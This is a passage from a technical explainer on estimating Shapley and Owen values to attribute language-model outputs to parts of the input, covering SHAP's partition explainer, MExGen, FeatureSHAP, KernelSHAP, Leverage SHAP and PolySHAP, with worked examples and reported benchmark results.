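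$$\omega_i = \sum_{H \subseteq \{1,\dots,m\} \setminus \{k\}} \;\sum_{T \subseteq B_k \setminus \{i\}} w(|H|, m)\, w(|T|, b)\,\bigl[v(Q_H \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_H \cup T)\bigr],$$

where $w(s,n) = s!\,(n-s-1)!/n!$ is the weight from the Shapley formula. The formula applies it once to the groups and once inside the player's own group. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences, it uses about 5.2 million coalitions instead of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. That is still too many to run on a large model, so practical methods also stop splitting early or sample.

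The Owen value splits an interaction equally among the groups involved, and then splits each group's share equally among its players that are involved. The Shapley value ignores the groups and splits the interaction equally among all the players involved. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if it has three facts, and the value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each fact has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the groups are paragraphs, with two of the facts in one paragraph and the third in another, each paragraph gets 1/2, so the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

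Both rules split an interaction between two players in half, so the two values can differ only when three or more players interact. "Not bad film" has the same scores under any grouping, because its only interaction is between "not" and "bad". The SHAP documentation notes that the two values also agree for linear models, which have no interactions.

### How the partition explainer uses a tree

The SHAP library's partition explainer applies this idea repeatedly, using a tree in which each group splits into two smaller ones until single tokens remain. Suppose a group consists of a left half $L$ and a right half $R$, and the players in $C$ are already present. The score of $L$ in this context is

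$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(C \cup L) - v(C)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(C \cup L \cup R) - v(C \cup R)\bigr].$$

The explainer measures each half, $L$ and $R$, once without the other and once with it. It then splits each half in both contexts. The library calls the results Owen values. A contributor on GitHub argues that they should be called Winter values, which extend Owen values to groups nested inside groups.

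Each split needs two new evaluations and creates four further tasks, so a balanced tree over $n$ tokens needs $2(n^2-1)/3$ evaluations, plus two for the empty and full inputs. For four tokens, the total is 12, compared with 16 for exact Shapley values. For 1,024 tokens, it is about 700,000, which takes 19 hours at 0.1 seconds per evaluation. That is far fewer than the $2^{1024}$ needed for exact values, but seven times the roughly 100,000 needed for 100 sampled orders.

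Most of the practical saving therefore comes from stopping early. In an older version of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the default budget is 500 evaluations. At each step, the explainer splits the group and context with the largest weighted change in output. If it divided the budget evenly over 1,024 tokens, it would get no further than groups of 32 to 64 tokens, but by following the largest changes it can reach single tokens in a few places. When the budget runs out, the explainer divides each unsplit group's credit equally among its tokens.

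A block of equally coloured words in a SHAP plot may only show where the explainer stopped splitting the text. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* page, giving credit to a whole group works well for text and images, where contiguous chunks are sensible units, but can be undesirable for tabular data. With no limit on model evaluations, the library's exact, permutation and partition explainers give the same answer if they all respect the same grouping tree, but that answer can differ from the ordinary Shapley values.

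The code also has a faster option that measures each half only with the other half present. Each split then creates two tasks instead of four, so 1,024 tokens take about 2,000 evaluations. However, a token's own score becomes its leave-one-out score, and the explainer spreads the leftover interactions over the groups where they arose.

### Refining only the highest-scoring groups

A simpler approach is to discard most of the text after each level. For example, it could use 100 sampled orders per level on a text of 10 paragraphs, each with 10 sentences of 10 words.

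| Step | Players | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Score all paragraphs | 10 | 1,000 |
| Score the sentences of the best two paragraphs | 20 | 2,000 |
| Score the words of the best three sentences | 30 | 3,000 |
| **Total** | | **6,000** |
| Score every word at once | 1,000 | 100,000 |

At 0.1 seconds per evaluation, this takes 10 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

The total assumes that the rest of the text stays in the prompt during the second and third steps. A chosen sentence can then score zero if it repeats a fact from a paragraph that always stays in. Keeping the unsplit paragraphs and sentences as players avoids this, but having 28 players in the second step and 55 in the third raises the total to 9,300 evaluations.

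A more serious problem is that opposing effects within a group can cancel out in the group's score. Suppose a paragraph in a film review praises the acting in one sentence, which adds 3 to a sentiment score, and condemns the plot in the next, which subtracts 3. Its other sentences add nothing. The paragraph scores 0, so the method discards it and never scores the two sentences, even though they may be the most influential in the review. It would instead split a paragraph whose only relevant sentence adds 1. Ranking paragraphs by absolute score doesn't help, since the absolute score is also 0. More sampling doesn't help either, because 0 is the paragraph's correct Shapley value.

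The partition explainer has a milder version of this problem. If a group has no net effect in one context, the explainer gives it the lowest priority there and splits it only if the budget lasts long enough. It may split the group sooner in another context where the effect is not zero.

In the film review, leave-one-out scores for all 100 sentences would show both effects with only 101 evaluations. But they would miss facts that two sentences state independently, and phrases within a sentence can still cancel each other out in the same way.

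### Sentences and phrases in long documents

MExGen, the method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, can divide a document into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. A parser finds the sentences and words, and another algorithm uses each sentence's grammatical structure to split it into phrases of at most ten words. In the experiments, MExGen first scored sentences. It then split the highest-scoring ones into phrases for summarisation or words for question answering, and scored everything again. The remaining sentences stayed whole but could still be removed, so the final explanation mixes sentences with smaller units.

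MExGen rescales the sentence scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1, then splits up to $k$ of the highest-scoring sentences that exceed a threshold. Because the ranking keeps the sign, the sentence that lowers the value most ranks last and is not split. For the larger models, the researchers split the highest-scoring quarter of the sentences in news articles and one sentence in each question-answering passage.

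MExGen can score units by leave-one-out or by adapted versions of LIME and SHAP. Standard LIME fits a linear model to randomly masked copies of the text and uses the coefficients as scores. By default it uses thousands of copies, regardless of the number of units. The adapted version, C-LIME, uses about 5 or 10 copies per unit and removes at most two or three units at a time, so every copy stays close to the original text.

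L-SHAP removes only units near the one it is scoring. Let $U_i$ be the units within a fixed distance of unit $i$, and let $K$ be the largest number of neighbours it removes. The score is

$$\xi_i = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{\substack{A \subseteq U_i \\ |A| \le K}} \binom{|U_i|}{|A|}^{-1}\bigl[v(N \setminus A) - v(N \setminus (A \cup \{i\}))\bigr].$$

For the larger models, $U_i$ contains one neighbour on each side, and $K$ is 2. The score is then the average of three effects: removing $i$ with both neighbours present, with one missing, and with both missing. Many of these removals also help score other units, so the method takes about four evaluations per unit. Like llmSHAP's sliding window, it can detect repetition only between units that are close together.

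For larger models, the first step takes even fewer evaluations because it uses only leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split. For an article of 20 sentences with eight phrases each, this step takes 21 evaluations. C-LIME then uses as many masked copies as the article has phrases, or 160, for a total of about 180 evaluations. However, redundant sentences can score low in the first step, in which case C-LIME never scores their phrases.

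The researchers tested MExGen on news summaries from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail and on questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD. They removed units in order, starting with the highest-ranked, until at least 20% of the tokens were gone, and measured how far the output moved from the original as they did so. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. Higher is better, and numbers are comparable only within a row. The partition explainer had at least as many evaluations as C-LIME and L-SHAP.

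| Data and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART (306 million parameters) | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
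| CNN/Daily Mail, Llama 3 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large (770 million) | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen did better in seven of the eight cases, so splitting along grammatical lines and concentrating on a few sentences seems to use a small budget well. The choice of scoring method mattered much less. Leave-one-out was always within about a tenth of the best variant, although on the larger models this is partly because all three variants used it to choose the sentences.

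The test also suits methods that remove only a few units at a time, since it starts from the full text and stops soon after a fifth of the tokens have been removed. The partition explainer removes much larger parts of the text, which the researchers suggest may be why it overtook MExGen in some cases as more tokens were removed. But grouping doesn't explain the whole advantage, because C-LIME clearly beat standard LIME on XSUM with DistilBART when both had the same units and budget.

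A user can also ask the model to rank the units itself, which takes only one generation. When the researchers asked Granite 3.3 (8 billion parameters) to rank units in XSUM articles, its ranking scored 9.5, compared with about 19 for MExGen using log-probabilities. DeepSeek-V3 came much closer on CNN/Daily Mail, scoring 13.5 against 14.1 for MExGen's C-LIME, but MExGen could only compare output texts in that test.

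It is less clear that readers want the extra detail. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, 56% preferred explanations with phrases and 44% preferred sentences alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Requirements and statements in code

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureSHAP, which uses the natural parts of a software task's input as players. When a model writes code, GPT-4.1 mini splits the instructions into parts such as a requirement or a description of the output. When a model summarises code, a parser separates the function's declaration from its top-level statements. FeatureSHAP removes these parts, runs the model again, and compares the new output with the original using a similarity measure for code or text.

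FeatureSHAP computes its scores with TokenSHAP's procedure. In the experiments, Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to 0, which reduces the procedure to a leave-one-out ranking. FeatureSHAP needed about 7 evaluations per explanation for code generation, whereas TokenSHAP needed about 142.

With GPT-4.1 nano, FeatureSHAP took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002 to explain generated code, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP. The number of evaluations fell by a factor of 20, but the time fell by a factor of only three or four, probably partly because splitting the instructions takes an extra model call. For code summaries, which need no such call, FeatureSHAP took 1.5 to 3.4 seconds on average, depending on the model, and TokenSHAP took 9 to 28 seconds.

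To test fidelity, the researchers adapted TokenSHAP's insertion test. They added an irrelevant sentence or statement to each input and measured how much credit it received. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B generated code from instructions containing a nonsensical sentence, FeatureSHAP gave that sentence an average credit of 0.010, compared with 0.054 from TokenSHAP and 0.167 from random scores. FeatureSHAP's median credit for the added text was zero for every model and task.

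This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers kept only inputs for which the insertion left the model's output exactly the same. FeatureSHAP removes the whole insertion at once, which restores the original input. If the model is deterministic, the output therefore stays the same, and the insertion's leave-one-out effect must be zero. TokenSHAP removes one token at a time and leaves the rest of the insertion in place, so the output may change. The test confirms that treating the insertion as one unit avoids spurious credit, but it can't show whether the scores of the relevant parts are right.

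Vitale and colleagues also showed six explanations to 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students, 8 master's students and 7 industry professionals. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. Participants saw no token-level explanations for comparison. They could judge only whether the highlighted parts seemed important, and the model may have relied on other parts. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the rest.

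### Who chooses the groups

An automatic splitter adds variation before scoring begins. Over ten runs on the same instructions, GPT-4.1 mini produced its most common split 86% of the time on average, but only 20% of the time in the worst case. Its splits were closer to a human's than splits at sentence ends were, with scores of 0.121 and 0.259 respectively on a 0-to-1 measure of disagreement. But one person made the reference splits, and Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that someone else could divide the instructions differently and get different scores.

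In the SHAP library, the user can supply the tree or let a clustering method build it. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* also presents a coalition explainer, which gives more control over the hierarchy. For images, *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the partition explainer's straight cuts with regions that follow the image content. It needs fewer splits to locate an important region, because a straight cut can run through an object.

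Even a reasonable grouping can affect the scores. In the example with three facts, if the paragraph break moves so that the first fact stands alone and the other two share a paragraph, the first fact's Owen value rises from 1/4 to 1/2, although the text and the model's behaviour are the same.

This matters more when scores determine payments. If an answer needs one document from each of two publishers, each document has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one publisher splits its document into two parts that are both necessary, each of the three players gets 1/3, and that publisher's share rises to 2/3. Grouping the documents by publisher and using Owen values keeps its share at 1/2, however many parts it creates.

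## Estimating Shapley values from a sample of coalitions

Even after grouping, there are usually too many players to compute exact Shapley values. An article of 30 sentences has about a billion coalitions, so most users estimate the scores from a small sample of them. The two standard estimators are permutation sampling, which averages marginal contributions over random orders of the players, and KernelSHAP, which fits a linear function to the values of random coalitions.

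### Permutation sampling

The earlier cost estimates assumed permutation sampling, which draws $m$ random orders, adds the players one at a time in each, and averages each player's marginal contributions. All orders share the empty and full coalitions, so the exact total is $m(n-1)+2$ evaluations.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the true Shapley value. Its standard error after $m$ sampled orders is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of player $i$'s marginal contributions across orders. In "not bad film", the word "not" contributes −1 in half the orders and 6 in the other half, so $\sigma_i$ is 3.5. The standard error is 0.35 after 100 orders and 0.175 after 400. Halving the error takes four times as many evaluations, and one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many. The sampled contributions also give an estimate of $\sigma_i$,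 so error bars need no extra model runs.

However small the sample is, the scores satisfy the efficiency and null-player axioms exactly.

The main weakness is that each evaluation contributes to the scores of only two players, the one that has just entered and the one about to enter. For example, the orders "not, bad, film", "bad, film, not" and "film, not, bad" together visit all eight coalitions, which is enough to compute the exact scores. But averaging the marginal contributions over these orders gives 1.33 for "not" and 0.67 for "bad", when the correct scores are 2.5 and −0.5.

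An estimator can use every evaluation for every player by taking a suitably weighted average of the values of the coalitions that contain player $i$ and subtracting the corresponding average for those that don't. Musco and Witter note in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) that this tends to be inaccurate because both averages vary so much. If the sampled coalitions with "film" happen to include "bad" more often than those without it, "film" could get a negative score because of "bad". Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues benchmarked an estimator of this kind, MSR, in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026). It was no better than permutation sampling on any of eight tasks, and on one its mean squared error was 200 times as large.

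### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP uses every evaluation for every player by fitting all the scores at once. It approximates the value function by

$$g(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

and chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} k(|S|)\,\bigl[v(S)-g(S)\bigr]^2, \qquad k(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

The weight $k(s)$ for a coalition of $s$ players is called the Shapley kernel. If the sum includes every coalition, the coefficients $\beta_i$ are exactly the Shapley values. The kernel is largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 100 players, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.01, and a coalition of 50 has a weight of about $4 \times 10^{-31}$, though there are far more coalitions of 50.

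For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so $g$ has to match $v$ exactly on both. This gives two constraints, $\beta_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and $\sum_i \beta_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

In "not bad film", the other six coalitions all have a weight of 1/3. The second constraint says that the three scores sum to 2, so $\beta_{\text{bad}} + \beta_{\text{film}}$ can be written as $2 - \beta_{\text{not}}$, and likewise for the other pairs of words. Leaving out the common factor of 1/3, the quantity to minimise becomes

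$$(\beta_{\text{not}}+1)^2 + (\beta_{\text{not}}-6)^2 + (\beta_{\text{bad}}+4)^2 + (\beta_{\text{bad}}-3)^2 + 2\beta_{\text{film}}^2.$$

The minimum is at 2.5, −0.5 and 0, which are the three Shapley values. For "not", the regression gives the average of the two marginal contributions, −1 and 6, and for "bad" it gives the average of −4 and 3.

With many players, KernelSHAP draws $B$ coalitions with probability proportional to $k$ and fits an ordinary least-squares regression to their values. The regression doesn't apply the kernel again, since the sampling has already done so. Write each coalition as a vector $z$ with a 1 for each player present and a 0 for each player absent. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give the solution in closed form, which can be written as

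$$\hat\phi = u - \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}\;\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}u - [v(N)-v(\varnothing)]}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad u = \hat A^{-1}\hat b,$$

where $\hat A$ is the average of $zz^{\top}$ over the sample and $\hat b$ the average of $z\,[v(z)-v(\varnothing)]$. The vector $u$ is the solution without the sum constraint. The rest of the formula works out how far $u$ misses the required total and spreads the difference over the players.

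Constraining the scores to sum to the correct total can distort them when the sample is small. Suppose KernelSHAP draws only the coalitions "not" and "bad", with values −1 and −4. The best fit gives the two words those values as their scores. For the total to be 2, "film" must then score 7, the largest of the three, even though it never matters.

Unlike permutation sampling, KernelSHAP isn't provably unbiased. Covert and Lee built an unbiased version by replacing $\hat A$ with its exact expected value, which doesn't depend on the model. On four tabular data sets, this version needed from 24 to more than 1,200 times as many samples as the original to reach the same mean squared error. Almost all of the original's error came from variance rather than bias. The unbiased version's disadvantage is easiest to see when the value function is additive, because the original then recovers it exactly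 once the sample determines all the coefficients, while the unbiased version still varies from sample to sample.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Choosing coalitions in complementary pairs improves either estimator with the least extra computation. Whenever the sample includes $S$, it also includes the coalition of players left out of $S$. In permutation sampling, this means following each order with its reverse.

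| Order of entry | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **−0.5** | **0** |

In this example, one order and its reverse are enough to give the exact Shapley values. The only interaction is between "not" and "bad", and whichever word enters second gets all the credit for it. Reversing the order changes which word enters second, so on average each gets half, as the Shapley value requires. The same holds for any number of players as long as no interaction involves more than two. The two orders take $2n$ evaluations for $n$ players, so 2,000 evaluations would give exact Shapley values for a thousand tokens that interacted only in pairs.

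This does not hold for larger interactions. In the earlier example where a correct answer needs three facts, the order $a$, $b$, $c$ gives contributions of 0, 0 and 1, and the reverse gives 1, 0 and 0. The averages are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, but the Shapley values are 1/3 each. A good estimate then needs more pairs of orders, and the error again falls with the square root of the number of pairs.

Pairing works the same way in KernelSHAP. Because of the sum constraint, a coalition $S$ and its complement both give information about the total score of the players in $S$. The regression fits that total to the average of the effect of adding $S$ to an empty input and the effect of removing $S$ from the full input.

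Fumagalli and colleagues explain the benefit by splitting the value function into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S)-v(N \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S)+v(N \setminus S)}{2}.$$

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part of $v$. If $v$ is even, a coalition and its complement always have the same value, so player $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$ is the negative of its contribution to the players outside $S \cup \{i\}$. The Shapley formula gives both contributions the same weight, so they cancel. A language model might show an even effect if removing any half of the prompt made its original answer less probable. This effect doesn't change the Shapley values, but it adds noise to all the scores estimated from an unpaired sample. Sampling coalitions in complementary pairs measures the odd part directly and removes that noise.

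Pairing requires an extra evaluation each time, so it may not help. If $v$ is purely odd, the complement's value is the negative of the value already measured, and a new coalition would have been more informative. Covert and Lee prove that pairing makes their unbiased version more precise per evaluation only under a condition on the value function. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove a benefit for KernelSHAP itself, and in their example 256 samples already gave very accurate estimates on average. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, Mayer and Wüthrich also showed that paired KernelSHAP is exact when interactions involve at most two players.

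Covert and Lee found that paired KernelSHAP needed, on average, about a ninth as many samples as unpaired KernelSHAP. The reduction ranged from 2.5-fold to 14-fold across their four data sets.

### Choosing the sizes of the coalitions

Pairing does not control the sizes of the sampled coalitions. If sizes are random, one sample may have too many small coalitions and another too few, which adds to the error. *Stratified sampling* fixes in advance how many coalitions of each size to draw. This removes the error due to uneven sizes but not the error due to which players are in the coalitions. The three rotated orders of "not bad film" put every word in each position once, but their average was still wrong because it mattered which word came before "not", rather than how many.

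KernelSHAP can also include all the very small and very large coalitions instead of sampling them. Only $n$ coalitions have one player and only $n$ have one player missing, and the kernel gives each of them a lot of weight. With 100 players, these 200 coalitions receive about 20% of KernelSHAP's random draws. At 1,000 draws, each would be drawn about once on average, but some would be drawn several times and others not at all. The SHAP library therefore evaluates every coalition of a given size once if the budget allows, then samples from the remaining sizes.

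Musco and Witter approach the choice of size through *leverage scores*, which measure how much each data point can affect a regression. A coalition has high leverage if few others provide similar information. Computing leverage scores normally requires going through every row of the data, and here there are $2^n-2$ rows. But in this regression they have a simple form. Once the sum constraint has been built in, each row becomes the vector $z - \tfrac{s}{n}\mathbf{1}$, whose squared length is $s(n-s)/n$. Multiplying by the row's weight and by $n$ gives

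$$\ell(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}},$$

with constant factors in the weights cancelling out. The sampling rule is therefore to pick a size from 1 to $n-1$, with all sizes equally likely, and then pick a random coalition of that size. This is close to Shapley's own "coalition formed at random". Because the rule no longer matches the kernel, the regression has to weight each sampled coalition by a factor proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$.

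With 100 players, leverage-score sampling makes 10% of its draws from coalitions with at most five players present or at most five missing, compared with 45% for KernelSHAP. It therefore samples coalitions of middle sizes more often.

The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, also uses pairing and avoids repeated coalitions. Its guarantee is that

$$B = O\!\left(n \log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)$$

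evaluations are enough, on average, to produce estimates $\tilde\phi$ that with probability $1-\delta$ satisfy

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} k(|S|)\,\bigl[v(S)-g_{\tilde\phi}(S)\bigr]^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\sum_{0<|S|<n} k(|S|)\,\bigl[v(S)-g_{\phi}(S)\bigr]^2.$$

Here $g_{\phi}$ is the additive function built from the true Shapley values, which has the smallest possible error. In words, the estimated scores almost certainly describe the full set of coalitions nearly as well as the true scores do, and the number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of players. Musco and Witter convert this into a bound on the scores themselves:

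$$\|\phi - \tilde\phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ measures how badly an additive function fits the value function. It is zero when there are no interactions.

Users can't rely on the guarantee to choose a budget. For "not bad film", $\gamma$ is about 4.7. In a long prompt with the same $\gamma$, keeping the squared error below 1% of the squared length of the score vector would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.002. With $\delta = 0.1$, the second term alone is then roughly 5,000 evaluations per player, times an unspecified constant. The guarantee also bounds only the combined error of all the scores, so a small score could still have the wrong sign. Musco and Witter note that later work proved comparable guarantees for ordinary KernelSHAP.

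Errors in practice are much smaller than the bound implies. Musco and Witter tested the methods on decision-tree models, whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. The table shows the median squared error at ten evaluations per player, as a fraction of the squared length of the true score vector. A value of 0.01 means the errors are about a tenth as large as the scores overall.

| Data set | KernelSHAP | SHAP library's KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
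|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.018 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
| Adult | 0.041 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| NHANES | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 0.088 | 0.016 | 0.0092 |

The SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP already includes pairing and a form of sampling without repeats, and these account for most of the improvement over the basic version. In Musco and Witter's ablations, pairing reduced the error by a factor of about four or more in every setting, while avoiding repeats hardly mattered when there were many players. Leverage SHAP roughly halved the remaining error on average, although on NHANES and Communities it reduced the error by a factor of about 1.8.

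In the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues, with about 100 evaluations per player, the mean squared error of permutation sampling was 3 to 16 times that of Leverage SHAP. It was 8 times as high on the task with DistilBERT, a small language model, and 14 players. Since squared error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, permutation sampling would need about 8 times as many evaluations to reach the same error on that task.

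None of these rules takes account of what the model does. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShapleyOG* that the rules are fixed before the first evaluation and distinguish coalitions at most by size, so they treat the words "bad" and "film" alike. Surrogates built from polynomials, trees or Gaussian processes can learn from the evaluations which players matter more.

### Deciding when the sample is large enough

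Covert and Lee show how to add error bars to KernelSHAP, which doesn't provide them itself. As coalitions accumulate for the main estimate, the user also computes several independent estimates from smaller batches of them and measures how much these estimates vary. This requires no further model evaluations. The variance of an estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so dividing the variance across batches of 100 by 50 approximates the variance of an estimate from 5,000.

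One stopping rule ends sampling when the ratio of the largest standard error to the gap between the highest and lowest scores falls below a threshold such as 0.01. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of coalitions, so if the ratio is 0.05 after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 0.01 will take about 25,000. A looser threshold may be fine if the user only wants to know which player matters most, but comparing two players with similar scores requires a standard error well below the difference between those scores.

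The sum constraint leaves the regression with $n-1$ unknowns, so it needs at least $n-1$ different coalitions to determine them. Pairing requires about twice as many evaluations, because a coalition and its complement give information about the same total. At that minimum, the regression fits the sample perfectly and averages out none of the noise.

### Budgets in two studies of language models

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, study systems that retrieve documents and have a language model answer from them. They treat the documents as the players and the probability of each token of the original answer as the value. They evaluate every coalition if that takes no more than ten evaluations per document, and otherwise stop at ten evaluations per document. For ten documents, this means evaluating 100 of the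 1,024 coalitions.

Their method, PMCSHAP, tries to estimate Shapley values more accurately from these evaluations. It draws 200 small sets of complementary pairs from the stored results, runs KernelSHAP on each set, and averages the scores. In a test with five documents and 20 evaluations, the averaged scores were closer to the exact Shapley values than those from a single KernelSHAP fit. Randl and colleagues also report that accuracy drops substantially when there are few evaluations.

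The test was easier than the main experiments. Its 20 evaluations covered more than half of the 32 possible coalitions of five documents, while the main experiments covered only a tenth of the coalitions of ten documents. Exact calculation is still feasible for ten documents, and doing it for a few dozen answers would have shown how accurate the scores were with the number of evaluations used in the main experiments.

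Even so, ten evaluations per document may be enough for some of the study's conclusions. Scores in the study were nearly binary, high for the documents the model used and close to zero for the rest. Even large sampling errors can leave a gap that wide intact, but they may change the order of the low-scoring documents. The first of the study's two measures of mismatch counts how often the model relied most on a document that the retriever had ranked low, so only the top-scoring document has to be identified correctly. The second counts how often the retriever's first choice ended up low in the model's ranking. If that document was one of several with scores near zero, its exact position could be mostly noise.

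*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used fewer coalitions per player for a harder problem. The players were 100 adjectives that could appear in an instruction to the model, and the value was 1 if the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly and 0 if it didn't. KernelSHAP used 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions. That took 57,000 calls per model and 285,000 for the five models, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,425,000.

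With two evaluations per adjective, a single question gives a very noisy estimate of each adjective's score. Each adjective appears in about half the coalitions, so its score depends on comparing roughly 100 answers given with it and 100 without. If the model's answers were coin flips, this comparison would have a standard error of 0.07, and separating the adjective's effect from those of the other 99 in the regression would add more error. Averaging over 285 questions reduces the 0.07 to about 0.004, or 0.002 if only a quarter of the questions are that uncertain.

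The largest average effects are far above this level. "Zany" scored −0.253 for DeepSeek-R1, and "advanced" scored 0.083 for Llama 3 70B. But the five adjectives that Malmqvist singled out for OpenAI's o3 had average scores no larger than 0.002 in magnitude, which are barely distinguishable from zero with this sample. Malmqvist accepts that the estimates for middle-ranking adjectives are noisier but argues that the budget is enough for the large effects, since the top ten adjectives for every model passed a significance test. However, the study chose those adjectives for their high scores in the same data, which makes the test easier to pass.

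Noise also affects the ranking. Malmqvist ranks adjectives by the average absolute size of their scores, and random errors increase this average even for a word with no effect. For the model phi-3, the top ten of 100 adjectives accounted for 13% of the total, compared with 10% if all were equal. The rankings from two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.002 for phi-3 and 0.019 for Llama 3 70B. Malmqvist concludes that the influential words depend on the task, but mostly random rankings would also produce correlations near zero. Repeating the experiment on the same questions with new coalitions would help distinguish the two explanations.

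The study's reproduction guide offers an optional script for correcting extreme scores, with a default threshold of 1,000. The true Shapley values here must be between −1 and 1, because adding an adjective changes a coalition's value by at most 1. A score as large as 1,000 would be a numerical failure, possibly from a regression whose sample barely determined the coefficients.

The follow-up experiments had the opposite problem of sampling too many coalitions. They used 80% of all the calls to study only five adjectives per model, and sampled 100 coalitions for each question and condition even though five adjectives have just 32. Evaluating each of the 32 once would have given exact Shapley values for the recorded answers with about 365,000 calls instead of 1.14 million. The extra calls were useful only to the extent that the models gave different answers to the same prompt.

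## Fitting richer surrogates and choosing coalitions adaptively

KernelSHAP fits an additive function to the sampled coalitions, so every interaction between players shows up as an error in the fit. In a small sample, these errors distort the scores, and which players they affect depends on which coalitions were sampled.

Suppose a user evaluates five coalitions of "not bad film": the empty one (value 0), the full phrase (2), "not" alone (−1), "bad" alone (−4) and "film" alone (0). The single-word values add up to −5 and the full phrase scores 2, so an additive fit has to distribute another 7 points among the words. KernelSHAP splits them equally, which gives 1.33 for "not", −1.67 for "bad" and 2.33 for "film", so "film" gets the highest score even though it never affects the value.

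Adding a term that counts only when "not" and "bad" are both present lets the surrogate fit all five values exactly. The coefficients are −1 for "not", −4 for "bad", 0 for "film" and 7 for the pair. Splitting the 7 equally between the two words gives the correct Shapley values of 2.5 for "not", −0.5 for "bad" and 0 for "film", using the same five evaluations.

However, someone had to choose that term. Five evaluations aren't enough to tell whether the missing 7 points come from the pair "not" and "bad" or the pair "bad" and "film", and a surrogate with all three pairs has more unknowns than those evaluations can determine.

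A surrogate also needs Shapley values that are easy to compute. Even though a surrogate is fast to evaluate, the exact formula for 100 players would take 40 trillion years at a nanosecond per coalition. A small neural network might fit the evaluations well, but the user would then have to sample coalitions again, although each evaluation would be faster. Polynomials, decision trees and certain Gaussian processes avoid this because their Shapley values have short formulas.

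### Polynomials with interaction terms

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, extend KernelSHAP with terms for groups of players. Their surrogate is

$$g(S) = \alpha_\varnothing + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T},\; T \subseteq S} \alpha_T,$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ contains every single player and any larger groups that the user includes. The coefficient $\alpha_T$ counts only if all members of $T$ are present. PolySHAP fits the coefficients with KernelSHAP's weights and constraints, then divides each one equally among the players in its group:

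$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}:\; i \in T} \frac{\alpha_T}{|T|}.$$

If the sample contains every coalition, this gives the exact Shapley values even when the polynomial fits badly. Finding the best additive fit means projecting onto the additive functions, which lie inside the larger set of polynomials. Projecting onto the polynomials first doesn't change the result, just as projecting a point onto a floor and then onto a line in that floor leads to the same place as projecting it directly onto the line.

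The number of terms grows quickly with the number of players. With 14 players, there are 105 terms for singles and pairs, and 469 with triples as well. With 100 players, there are 5,050 and 166,750. A thousand tokens have 500,500 singles and pairs, and because the regression needs at least one evaluation per term, fitting them all would take nearly 14 hours at 0.1 seconds per evaluation. PolySHAP can also include only some of the groups. In the experiments, including half of the pairs gave a notable improvement, though including all of them did better.

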